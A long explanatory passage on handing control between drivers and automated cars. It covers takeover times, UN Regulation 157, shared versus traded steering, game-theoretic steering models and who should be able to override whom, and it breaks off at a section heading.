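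Handovers are prone to mode errors because a driver can take back one function without the others. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets technical requirements for conditional automation on motorways. Under these requirements, braking harder than the system overrides its speed control, but switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. Otherwise the system keeps steering and issues a transition demand, though a driver used to cancelling cruise control with the brake pedal might assume that everything is off.

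The opposite mistake, believing that a disengaged system is still steering, is more dangerous because nobody is steering the car. The regulation reduces this risk by forbidding the car to switch automatically from conditional automation to a lesser mode that keeps steering or holding the speed, so the driver has to do both after a handover. Emergency functions stay on, and the car may gradually reduce some corrective steering while the driver gets used to the wheel.

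### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the transition demand, or from the critical event if there was no demand, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Across 520 sets of experimental conditions, the average takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The range and standard deviation don't include the variation among individual drivers within each set.

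The researchers fitted a statistical model to separate the causes. In the baseline case, the demand is urgent and comes with a sound, the driver is looking at something other than the road but not holding a device, and there is no other traffic to consider. The model's estimate for this case is 2.15 seconds.

| One change from the baseline | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Low urgency | 3.43 seconds |
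| Medium urgency | 2.75 seconds |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 seconds |
| Demand has no sound | 2.66 seconds |
| Driver must allow for other traffic | 2.58 seconds |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 seconds |
| Demand also includes a vibration | 1.80 seconds |
| Partial instead of conditional automation | 1.62 seconds |

The effects multiply. Holding a device adds 26% to the time a driver needs to take over, and other traffic adds 20%, so even in an urgent case, a driver holding a tablet on a busy road would take about 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds.

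Low urgency has the largest effect on response times because drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. The figures therefore reflect both how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to, so slower responses in calm situations do not mean that drivers are less capable.

Drivers were also about one second faster on their second takeover than on their first in experiments that compared the two. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under more than one set of conditions, so many of the recorded times come from drivers who had recently practised. A driver whose car has not issued a takeover demand for months may be slower. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

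Only five of the studies used a real car, and drivers may respond less urgently in a simulator because they know they cannot get hurt. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, although these drivers matter most for safety.

### Why a fast reaction is not a good one

A car travelling at 33 metres per second that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 33² ÷ (2 × 7) = 78 metres to stop. If the driver takes 2.7 seconds to react, the car travels another 89 metres before braking, for a total of 167 metres. So the warning must come at least 167 ÷ 33 = 5.1 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle without braking.

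That is enough only for a driver who takes over in the average time. If the driver takes about 5.6 seconds, which is two standard deviations above the mean, the car would need 263 metres and 8 seconds' warning.

Drivers react faster when they get less warning. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Eriksson and Stanton, which gives the mean takeover time for the most common warning times. The last column applies those times to the car in the example.

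| Warning before the obstacle | Mean takeover time | Result at 33 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | Hits the obstacle at 55 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | Hits the obstacle at 49 km/h |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | Stops 31 metres short |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | Stops 53 metres short |

The drivers who respond fastest have the worst crash, since they responded quickly only because they had little time. The calculation also assumes that everyone brakes equally well. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers who were short of time or mentally overloaded responded quickly but braked or steered too violently.

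Takeover time doesn't measure how well a driver takes over, because it ends at the driver's first input. Many of the studies define that input as turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way, so a driver who jerks the wheel towards an occupied lane would count as having taken over successfully.

### Letting go gradually

How the system releases control may affect what happens after the driver first touches the wheel. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) proposes that the driver and the system steer together during the handover, with the system helping more when the car strays from its intended path. Unlike lasting shared steering, this arrangement ends after a few seconds.

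The method gives each party a weight between 0 and 1:

system's weight = min(0.5 + *k*₁*y* + *k*₂*θ*, 1)

driver's weight = 1 − system's weight

Here *y* is the car's distance from the path, *θ* is the error in its direction, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the system responds to each. With invented values of 0.2 per metre for *k*₁ and 1 per radian for *k*₂, the system and the driver each have a weight of 0.5 when the car is exactly on course. If the car is 1 metre off the path and its direction is wrong by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the system's weight rises to 0.8 and the driver's falls to 0.2.

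The weights set how heavily each party's cost function penalises being off course. The software then calculates a Nash equilibrium for the turning forces that the two parties apply to the wheel, so the weights affect the division of steering force only indirectly.

Shehmar and colleagues simulated lane changes at 120 km/h, with a five-second transition. They scored each method on a total error that combines departures from the path, sideways slip and the driver's steering. In a double lane change, sharing control equally throughout the transition produced 10.64% less error than an abrupt handover. They report a further reduction of 14.44% for the adaptive method, but don't make clear whether this is relative to equal sharing or to the abrupt handover.

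Steering was also gentler with the adaptive method. For one simulated driver in the double lane change, steering input ranged from −1.8 to +1.0, compared with −3.2 to +2.1 after an abrupt handover.

The comparison favours the gradual methods in two ways. The abrupt handover happened at the start of the five seconds, so its driver got no help while the others were still getting some. The score also counts the driver's own steering as error, so any method that leaves more of the work to the system has an advantage.

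More seriously, the formula keeps the driver's weight at or below 0.5 during the transition, then raises it to 1 when the time is up. Even a driver who steers perfectly for five seconds receives half of the authority all at once. The formula also uses the car's error, regardless of who is steering. If the driver never touches the wheel but the system keeps the car close to its path, the error stays small and the formula rates the driver as competent. The system then stops steering at the end of the transition, even though the driver has not taken over.

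Shehmar and colleagues built their simulated drivers from recordings of ten people, aged 23 to 32, who drove manually in a simulator. None of the ten took over from an automated system, and the researchers leave that test to future work. Their results support handing back control gradually once a driver is ready, but because the simulated drivers always steered, the results cannot show whether a driver who has been reading is ready.

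### What Regulation 157 requires

The United Nations regulation covers cars that drive themselves within set limits at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. When such a system reaches a limit, it issues a transition demand, which is a request for the human to take over. The system must keep driving during the demand. It may slow the car but normally may not stop it during that time.

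For a car that stays at 33 metres per second until the fallback begins, the sequence is:

| Time since the demand began | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car shows a light and adds a sound or something the driver can feel | 0 metres |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The demand becomes more insistent and must include something the driver can feel | 132 metres |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, the minimal-risk manoeuvre begins and the hazard lights come on | 330 metres |
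| About 18 seconds | The car stops, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared | 466 metres |

The system should aim not to brake harder than 4 metres per second squared during the manoeuvre, apart from very brief jolts to get the driver's attention. After a severe failure, it may brake harder and may start the manoeuvre at once.

For an expected event, such as the end of the motorway, the system must begin the demand early enough to complete the whole sequence and stop the car before the event if the driver does nothing. In the example, that means at least 466 metres ahead. For an unexpected event, such as missing lane markings, the system must begin the demand as soon as it detects the event.

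The driver therefore may not get ten seconds' warning before every hazard. If a stationary car is less than ten seconds away when it comes into view, the system has to deal with it. The regulation requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates, a task that BlueCruise left to the driver.

The car must also keep checking whether the driver could respond. It needs at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Without them, it warns the driver, and it must issue a transition demand after at most 15 seconds of warning. It also issues one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

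When the demand begins, films and games on the car's screens must stop, but this does not affect a tablet in the driver's hands. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices at all if a takeover could be urgent, and suggest that a mounted display would be safer.

The driver can complete the handover by steering firmly enough to override the system, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are mainly looking at the road. This check is a better safeguard than a timer, but it can be wrong. In Philadelphia, the monitoring software classified the Ford's driver as attentive when she was probably looking at a phone. And a driver who is looking at the road may not yet understand what is there.

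### Whether a fallback stop makes a late human harmless

If the car can stop by itself, in many situations it doesn't matter whether the driver responds in 3 seconds, 30 seconds or not at all. A driver who falls asleep might go undetected for 30 seconds, then miss a 15-second warning and a 10-second transition demand. With 8 seconds of braking, the car would stop after about a minute and nearly 2 kilometres, but a working system would be driving the whole time.

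The argument is weaker once the car has stopped. The system must stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder. Above 60 km/h, the regulation permits only systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre. But if there is no hard shoulder, or no gap in the traffic, the car stops in its own lane.

A car stopped in a motorway lane at night is the same hazard that the Ford's driver failed to notice in San Antonio. Its hazard lights will help, but a driver approaching at 33 metres per second who takes 2.7 seconds to react still needs 167 metres to stop. That driver may also be relying on a cruise control that ignores stationary vehicles at that speed. A driver who takes back control late is therefore harmless only if other drivers are paying attention.

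A severe failure is another exception. The system may then be unable to meet the regulation's requirements, and the regulation requires only that it aim for a safe transition back to the driver. The driver's response matters most in these cases, which carmakers try to make rare by adding backups. AFPBB News' *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* (2026), a report from China, quotes a manager at the carmaker Changan who says that if the main controller or the steering fails in its Level 3 car, a backup brings the car safely to a stop.

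A driver who responds late, partway through the minimal-risk manoeuvre, can also make things worse. Two seconds into the manoeuvre, the car in the example has slowed to 25 metres per second (90 km/h) in traffic travelling at 119 km/h. If the driver grabs the wheel and looks ahead, the system may switch off and stop braking. The driver then has to decide whether to speed up, pull over or keep slowing, after perhaps a second of looking at the road. Leaving the system in control would have been safer if the car was heading for a good place to stop.

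If the driver misses a demand to take over, the fallback protects the people in the car from most of the consequences. Traffic behind the car still bears some of the risk, and the fallback works only if the equipment it needs is still working.

### Which cars still offer conditional automation

In late 2026, private buyers have very few systems to choose from. The two established ones, both German, are being phased out, and most of their likely successors are at least a year away.

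| Maker | Position on conditional automation |
|---|---|
| BMW | Dropping its system this year |
| Mercedes-Benz | Halted its US programme; expected to drop its current system this year; plans an upgraded one in a few years |
| Stellantis | Shelved its programme in 2025 |
| BAIC | Approved for designated roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h |
| Changan | Approved for congested traffic in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h |
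| Volkswagen | Testing in Hefei, China; aims to deliver cars in 2027 |
| Ford | Plans a system on affordable electric models from 2028 |
| General Motors | Plans to start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ |

As of April 2026, both German systems were still on the market in very limited numbers, according to S&P Global. Mercedes had been the only carmaker to offer one in the United States but had stopped by February, according to the Reuters report *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (TimesLIVE, 2026).

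The Chinese approvals date from December 2025. Drivers of these cars may look away briefly but may not close their eyes for long, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. The cars have official number plates, but the Changan manager told AFPBB News in February that ordinary consumers could not buy them and could only book a ride.

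The market seems likely to grow next in China. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen has begun testing there. A mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars takes effect in July 2027, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. But Gasgoo's *Guangdong Province advances L3 autonomous driving access pilots* (2026) shows that in November officials in Guangdong were still urging carmakers to apply for approval and road trials, so permission is not yet routine.

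### Why makers left, and why others are coming

S&P Global reports that the German systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000. Until recently they worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes has raised its limit to 95 km/h, but BMW's head of research and development said in March that demand was too low to make such a system profitable.

National laws kept the market small as well. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to Regulation 157, but S&P Global says only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have written the latest version into national law. Carmakers also take on liability while a Level 3 system is driving, which they avoid with hands-free partial automation.

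According to a McKinsey industry survey cited by TimesLIVE, a Level 3 motorway system also costs up to $1.5 billion to develop, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. John Krafcik, a former head of the driverless-taxi company Waymo, said that carmakers and customers who had tried Level 3 were finding that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze".

Ford argues for entering the market on the grounds that the technology gives drivers time back. Doug Field, who leads its electric vehicle work, believes that it can do so affordably. Carmakers also want to earn something from what they have already spent on automation. General Motors plans to expand its system but has no dates. After the Cadillac, the system will spread to large petrol SUVs and pickups and then to crossovers, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford,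 2026).

Some executives and industry experts doubt that passing control back and forth can be made safe at all. Handovers can also make a system less appealing, because someone who has paid to be able to read on the way to work will not want to take over whenever it rains. According to S&P Global, the German systems switched off regularly, which disappointed customers.

The newer systems could issue fewer transition demands by working at higher speeds, on more roads and in worse weather, but drivers would then get less practice at answering them. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take over about one second faster the second time than the first, which suggests that this lost practice could matter. A car at 120 km/h travels about 33 metres in one second.

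## When both steer at once

Many lane-keeping assistants use haptic shared control, in which the driver and the system both apply torque, or turning force, to the same steering wheel. In input blending, each gives a steering command, and software combines the two into a single command that the car carries out.

### Two torques on one wheel

Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, describe an early form of haptic steering. A motor pulls the wheel towards the angle that the software has calculated, much as a spring would:

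system's torque = *K*ₛ(*θ*ₛ − *θ*)

Here *θ* is the wheel's actual angle, *θ*ₛ is the system's target and *K*ₛ is the stiffness of the spring. The driver's hold on the wheel acts like a second spring, with stiffness *K*ₕ and target *θ*ₕ. If friction, the wheel's inertia and the tyres' tendency to straighten are small enough to ignore, the wheel settles where the two torques cancel out:

*θ* = (*K*ₕ*θ*ₕ + *K*ₛ*θ*ₛ) / (*K*ₕ + *K*ₛ)

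Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driver holds the wheel straight with a stiffness of 0.3 newton-metres per degree, while the system pulls towards 4 degrees right with a stiffness of 0.1. The wheel settles at 1 degree right, and the driver feels a pull of 0.3 newton-metres. If the driver tenses their arms and triples their stiffness, the wheel moves back to 0.4 degrees. If they let go, it turns the full 4 degrees. The driver can therefore change their share of the steering at any moment without pressing a button.

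Griffiths and Gillespie tested the idea on 11 people in a simple simulator. The participants had to follow the centreline of a winding road while avoiding 30 posts that the software could not detect, so they could not leave all the steering to the system. Haptic assistance improved their lane-keeping by at least 30%. In one experiment, the screen stayed blank unless the driver asked for a brief view, and assistance reduced the need to look by 29%. In another, it shortened reaction times by only 18 milliseconds. The reduced need to look could also be a drawback on a real road, because drivers who can steer with fewer glances may look at the road less often.

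The same approach can work for speed. *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022) applies it to the pedals, combining the driver's input with an automatic controller's.

### Mixing two commands

In *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020), a review by Wang, Na and colleagues, the basic formula for blending is:

executed command = *λu*ₕ + (1 − *λ*)*u*ₛ

The driver's command is *u*ₕ, the system's is *u*ₛ, and *λ* (lambda) is the driver's share of the steering, from 0 to 1. The driver steers alone when *λ* is 1, and the system steers alone when it is 0.

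Haptic steering produces a similar average, in which *λ* equals *K*ₕ / (*K*ₕ + *K*ₛ), or 0.75 in the example above. Blending the same two targets with that *λ* would also turn the car 1 degree right. But the driver's hands would stay at the straight-ahead position, because blended steering replaces the mechanical link with electronics. Unless designers added an artificial pull, the driver would have to notice the turn by watching the road.

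A fixed *λ* gives a drowsy driver as much influence as an alert one, so many designs vary it. One method, which began with wheelchairs and industrial robots, varies it according to risk. The driver has full control while their actions are safe, and the system takes over if those actions become dangerous. Between these two cases, a transitional rule combines the driver's input with the system's.

*λ* can also follow the driver's condition. A smooth curve avoids sudden jumps:

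*λ* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*z* − *z*₀)))

Here *z* is a score for how active the driver is, *z*₀ is the score at which the two parties have equal shares, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *z*₀ is 0.5 and *k* is 10, a score of 0.8 gives the driver 95% of the steering and a score of 0.2 gives them 5%. Wang and colleagues print a minus sign in place of the first plus. That must be a mistake, because with a minus sign *λ* would never fall between 0 and 1.

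Other designs adjust their help to the driver's workload. Drivers need the most help when they have too little to do and may be drowsy, or too much and cannot keep up, so a graph of help against workload is U-shaped. If a bend requires 3 newton-metres of torque, such a system might supply 2.4 for a drowsy or overloaded driver and 0.9 for one who is comfortably busy. Some versions judge the driver's activity from the steering angle, but small steering movements may only mean that the road is straight.

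Authority could also depend on confidence. Griffiths and Gillespie compare shared steering to two people doing a manual task together, where each can express confidence by holding more firmly. A car could likewise pull harder when its sensors give a clear picture. This would help only if its confidence were well calibrated, since an overconfident system could pull hard even when it was wrong.

The risk-based rule can fail in a related way when the sensors miss an obstacle. A driver who swerves around it will appear to be leaving the lane for no reason, so the software may classify the swerve as dangerous and reduce the driver's share of control even though the driver is right.

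### When the average is worse than either plan

Suppose a large box is lying in the middle of a wide road, with room to pass on both sides. The human steers 10 degrees left and the system steers 10 degrees right. Either plan would work, but with *λ* at 0.5, the blended command is:

(0.5 × −10) + (0.5 × 10) = 0

The car drives straight into the box. Moving *λ* slightly away from 0.5 doesn't help much. If the car needs to steer at least 6 degrees to either side to miss the box, any *λ* between 0.2 and 0.8 causes a crash. A gradual transfer of control from one party to the other passes through this whole range.

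Haptic steering also leaves the wheel pointing straight ahead if the driver and the automation are equally stiff. If each has a stiffness of 0.2 newton-metres per degree, the driver feels a pull of 2 newton-metres to the right. The driver therefore feels the disagreement directly and can respond with the same hands, whereas with blending the first sign might be that the car is not turning. Relaxing lets the wheel turn right. Holding it at 10 degrees left takes 4 newton-metres, which at the rim of a 38-centimetre wheel is about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water.

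A driver who feels the wheel pull right cannot tell from the pull why the system is steering that way. It may have detected a car on the left, or it may be following a faulty map. The driver also cannot tell who should give way. If the driver relaxes just as the software weakens its own torque, both have given way and the wheel stays near the centre. Resolving the disagreement also takes time, and at 100 km/h the car travels 14 metres in half a second.

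Software can try to detect the disagreement. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, multiply each party's torque by the car's sideways velocity. The result is positive if that party is pushing the way the car is moving and negative if it is resisting. When the driver intends something different from what the system is steering toward, the system reduces its contribution so that the driver can change lanes smoothly. In a perfect stalemate, however, the car has no sideways velocity, so both results are zero and this measure alone would not reveal the conflict.

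Another solution is for the system to adopt the driver's plan. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) built a controller that recalculates its path every 0.3 seconds, starting from the current steering angle. If the driver has begun to turn left, the next path is more likely to go left too. But each path relies on measurements that are 0.3 to 0.6 seconds old, so the system may keep pulling right for a moment after the driver starts to turn left.

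Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this controller with 11 drivers in a situation much like the one with the box. At 10 metres per second, each run included ten obstacles on the centreline, which came into view 40 metres ahead. Two were invisible to the driver, two were undetectable by the system, and both parties could detect the other six. The experiment compared three ways to combine the parties:

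| Arrangement | Who starts a change of control | Where it did worst |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Driver, with a button | Obstacles the system missed |
| Active safety | System, when it predicts a collision | Obstacles the driver could not see |
| Haptic sharing | Neither; both stay on the wheel | Best overall |

Working together reduced collisions with obstacles that only one party could detect. But the teams occasionally hit obstacles that both could detect, which the researchers saw less often when either drove alone. Some of these crashes may have happened because the two parties chose to pass on opposite sides. Faults affected four obstacles in ten, far more than on a real road, which favours any arrangement that lets one party cover for the other.

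### Steering as a game

Instead of fixing *λ* by a rule, engineers can treat the driver and the system as two players who each try to stay near their own preferred path with little effort. In a one-step version of the box example, let *h* and *s* be the degrees of steering that the human and the system add, with left as negative. The wheel turns by *h* + *s*, and each player's cost is:

- human: *J*ₕ = (*h* + *s* + 10)² + *h*²
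- system: *J*ₛ = (*h* + *s* − 10)² + *s*²

The first term in each line is the squared path error and the second is the squared effort. In a Nash solution, each player's input is the best response to the other's:

*h*\* minimises *J*ₕ(*h*, *s*\*), and *s*\* minimises *J*ₛ(*h*\*, *s*)

This gives *h* = −(10 + *s*)/2 and *s* = (10 − *h*)/2. Both equations are true only when the human steers 10 degrees left and the system steers 10 degrees right.

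A Stackelberg solution has a leader and a follower. If the system leads:

*s*\* minimises *J*ₛ(*R*(*s*), *s*), where *R*(*s*) = −(10 + *s*)/2 is the human's best response

A cooperative solution instead minimises the sum of the two costs.

| Solution | Human | System | Car steers | Human's cost | System's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 10° left | 10° right | Straight | 200 | 200 |
| Stackelberg, system leads | 8° left | 6° right | 2° left | 128 | 180 |
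| Stackelberg, human leads | 6° left | 8° right | 2° right | 180 | 128 |
| Cooperative | 0° | 0° | Straight | 100 | 100 |

When the system leads here, the car still ends up slightly on the human's side. The system calculates that each extra degree it steers right makes the human steer another half a degree left, so it steers right less. Both players still do better than in the Nash solution because they waste less effort opposing each other.

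All four solutions hit the box. The costs measure only how far the car is from each player's preferred path, so driving straight ahead counts as a compromise. If both players also faced a heavy penalty for hitting the box, the game would have equilibria to the left and right of it. The players would then need a way to choose between these equilibria, as in the simpler game where each player either drives or defers.

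Working controllers solve such games repeatedly over a predicted stretch of road. Wang and colleagues list applications since 2011 that range from stability control to lane changes, nearly all noncooperative. They also point out that many driver models assume the software has the driver's exact intended path, which is not always the case. If the software uses a path to the right as the driver's target when the driver is going left, it will calculate the equilibrium of the wrong game.

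The two haptic experiments involved 22 people in total. Griffiths and Gillespie's controller pulled towards a target, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' controller planned its own path, but neither chose its steering by solving a game. The results support the idea that people can share a wheel with a controller, but do not show that people steer as either a Nash or a Stackelberg model predicts.

### When the driver's behaviour changes

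People drive differently under pressure, so even a good model of a driver may be right only part of the time. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) represents this as random switching between two modes. The paper covers speed and gaps during a lane change, not steering.

The mode depends on how difficult the task is:

difficulty = (speed × preferred time gap) / ((1 − risk tolerance) × distance to the car ahead)

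The researchers estimated a preferred gap of 1.09 seconds and a risk tolerance of 0.3 from recorded traffic. With these values, a driver at 10 metres per second has a difficulty of 0.78 when the car ahead is 20 metres away and 1.04 when it is 15 metres away. When difficulty rises above 1, the driver enters the high-difficulty mode and responds more to the speed of the car ahead and less to their own preferred speed. The fitted rates imply that drivers spend about 22 seconds in the low-difficulty mode before switching, and about 9 seconds in the high-difficulty mode.

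The system cannot observe the mode directly. It has to estimate it, and the simulation makes it misjudge 5% of switches. It then adds its own acceleration or braking to the driver's:

total acceleration = human's + system's

The system is meant to stop disturbances in speed from growing as they pass down a line of cars. If the car in front brakes and speeds up again, the speed of the car behind should vary by no more than the front car's did. In 100 simulated runs with a model of a human driver driving alone, the disturbance grew by 59% on average. With the system's help, it shrank by 14%. In one example, the system also shortened a lane change from 7.5 to 4.6 seconds.

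This system supplied about 76% of the total control effort, so Wu and colleagues designed a second version that is penalized for intervening. A moderate penalty reduced its share and made the ride smoother, but the lane change took about 6 seconds. When they replayed a real lane change recorded in California, disturbances still grew by a factor of 2.02 with the system's help, compared with 2.28 without it.

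Wu and colleagues describe their method as preserving the driver's authority. The driver's input always counts in full, but this does little to guarantee authority if the system can cancel that input. For example, if the driver accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and the system brakes by the same amount, the car's speed stays the same. In one simulation, the first version's input peaked in the opposite direction to the driver's. A real driver might respond by pressing the pedal harder, but the simulated driver reacts only to the traffic.

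### Abbink's case for sharing

De Winter and colleagues debated in front of students for ten years whether designers should use shared steering at all, and then wrote up the argument. They start from six pitfalls of automation: people lose track of the situation or of which mode is active, lose their skills, have too little to do and then suddenly too much, take more risks, rely on the system too much, or refuse to use it.

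David Abbink argues that these pitfalls come from trading control, not from automation itself. A driver who feels the system's steering all the time can learn what it does well and notice when it goes wrong. The driver also stays in practice and can correct the system without switching it off. He compares this to riding a horse, where rider and animal learn about each other through touch.

Abbink thinks drivers should share the steering with an automated system as long as they are responsible for catching its failures. By that test, hands-free partial automation such as BlueCruise is the wrong design. Once a system is reliable enough for the manufacturer to accept responsibility while it drives, he prefers that the driver and the system trade control instead.

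His most striking evidence is a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had been supervising the automation left the road.

Abbink also cites a simulator study by Mulder and colleagues (2012), in which a human and a haptic guidance system kept to the lane better together than either did alone. But the system tested alone was the same gentle guidance with nobody holding the wheel, so the study does not show that the two together would keep to the lane better than a system designed to steer by itself.

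### De Winter's case for trading

Joost de Winter replies that shared steering barely improves on manual driving. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road averaged 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre when steering manually and 7.4 when sharing the steering. On a wider road in another study, sharing reduced the distance from 23 centimetres to 14 or 16. Automated steering can already hold a lane very accurately, so he sees no reason to include a human if lane-keeping is the aim.

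He also argues that sharing control has some of the same pitfalls. Drivers in one experiment averaged 113.3 km/h with shared steering and 105.7 km/h without it, though gradually weakening the assistance at high speed prevented the increase. Drivers may lose track of the mode because the torque is sometimes too weak to feel. Research on learning movements suggests that physical guidance can hinder skill development. When the driver tries to change lanes but the system steers to stay in the lane, they will pull against each other, which may annoy drivers enough to switch the system off.

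On safety, de Winter thinks Flemisch and colleagues tested a very unlikely coincidence, a complete sensor failure just before a bend. He would compare the crashes that automation causes with those it prevents, particularly in emergencies, where a driver's hesitant steering can spoil a correct automated manoeuvre.

This comparison is sensible, but it depends on how often each kind of failure happens. Neither man can get those frequencies from a simulator, where researchers decide when the system fails.

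### Where they agree

Bastiaan Petermeijer, the third author, suggests that the two are thinking of different roads. Trading control suits simple environments, where the system can detect its limits early and give the driver plenty of time to take over. In moderately complex environments, failures are harder to predict, and sharing control works better because the driver can correct them at once. In the most complex places, such as busy city centres, the driver may have to steer alone, so sharing control doesn't remove the need for handovers.

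The three present this as common ground, but their graph of performance against complexity shows a hypothesis rather than measurements. It also combines the road's difficulty with the system's ability. The motorway in San Antonio was straight and lit, about as simple as a road can be, yet trading control failed there because the car did not respond to a stationary vehicle. Petermeijer adds that proper safeguards must be in place, such as the car being able to bring itself to safety, and BlueCruise did not meet that condition.

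The main claims in the debate have very different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Sharing improves lane-keeping compared with manual steering | Simulator experiments, with gains of roughly 1 to 9 centimetres |
| Drivers correct silent failures better when sharing | Experiments with simulated failures |
| Drivers go faster when sharing | A simulator experiment |
| Sharing protects driving skills better than trading | Argument; no long-term comparison |
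| Hands on the wheel keep the driver's mind on the road | Plausible, but with little evidence |
| Sharing is best at medium complexity and trading at low | Hypothesis |

### Direct comparisons

Few experiments have compared sharing and trading control with the same automation. In one that Petermeijer and colleagues ran on a test track in 2022, the system steered uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers trading control took over, which switched the system off. Those sharing control could correct the steering without switching the system off, but felt it pulling against them. The drivers preferred sharing.

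Sharing may also help during a handover. *Transitioning back from SAE-L3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* describes a simulator experiment in which 30 drivers had to avoid a stationary car 5 or 7 seconds ahead, with either an abrupt transfer of control or haptic assistance. *SAE Level-3 Automation* (2021), a summary of what appears to be the same study, reports that haptic sharing improved safety and performance. It adds that the assistance should adapt to the urgency of the situation and the driver's intentions.

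*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), by George, Suryana and colleagues, including Abbink, is the most recent comparison. In it, 24 people overtook slower traffic on a simulated country road, controlling only the steering while the speed was fixed at 50 km/h. In every automated trial, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. When control was traded, the system's steering switched off if the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque. It gradually returned after the driver's torque had stayed below that level for more than a second.

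| Measure | Sharing compared with trading |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter by 1.33 standard deviations |
| Highest torque the driver applied | Lower by 0.57 standard deviations |
| Smallest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer by 0.35 standard deviations |
| Conflict between the two torques | No clear difference |
| Smoothness of the car's path | No clear difference |

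The large difference in reaction time may be partly due to how the researchers measured it. In the trading condition, a response began when the driver took over, while in the sharing condition it began when the driver's and the system's torques conflicted. A driver who is holding the wheel firmly can produce this conflict as soon as the system pulls the other way, before making any decision. Time to collision is the fairer measure because it had the same definition in both conditions, but it showed a much smaller difference. The *p*-value of 0.03 for that difference is weak evidence, given that eight measures were compared.

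The experiment also gives de Winter some support. Sharing did not reduce conflict between the torques, and the more conflict there was, the less drivers felt the car understood them. But the trading version tested had no warnings or requests to take over, which a commercial system might provide. George and colleagues say that neither version was state of the art and treat their results as preliminary.

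The experiment also could not test Abbink's central claim, that sharing control keeps drivers from becoming complacent. The researchers had told participants that the automation might cause collisions, and it failed in every trial, about once every 100 seconds of automated driving. Participants therefore had good reason to stay alert whether or not they were sharing control.

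## Who may override whom

With shared steering, a driver who pushes hard enough can usually overpower the system. Many engineers and lawmakers want drivers to be able to override everything else an automated vehicle does, too. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if this means the human must always be in control, a car is not even allowed to brake automatically.

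### The argument for the human's last word

The usual case for giving the human final authority has three premises:

1. The human is responsible for what the vehicle does, and nobody should have to answer for something they could not prevent.
2. The human knows things that the system does not.
3. The system makes mistakes, and the human can correct them.

The conclusion is that the human should always be able to override the system and should never be overridden by it. In Flip-Team, this would mean setting *p*, the chance that a human's override succeeds, to 1.

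Lawmakers and courts decide who bears the responsibility that the first premise treats as fixed. In 2025, for example, a Florida jury held Tesla partly liable for a crash in which the driver had overridden Autopilot with the accelerator. Inagaki and Sheridan add that it may be unwise to blame drivers just because they had all the authority if they had almost no time to act. Holding a driver responsible afterwards also doesn't undo the harm to a pedestrian the car has hit.

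The driver and the system may each detect things that the other misses. A driver may understand, for example, that a police officer is waving traffic through a red light. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish between noticing something, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver can fail at any of these, or do all three correctly and still not have enough time to act.

The third premise holds only when the driver notices the system's mistake soon enough. The driver can also be wrong to override the system, and if the system may never override the driver, nothing in the car can correct that error.

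People who think the human should have the last word can reply that a software error can recur in every car of the same model, while a bad driver endangers the people around one car. This is a good reason to let drivers cancel what the system does, but it doesn't show that the system should never act first or that any press of a pedal should cancel its action.

### A fully pressed accelerator in Texas

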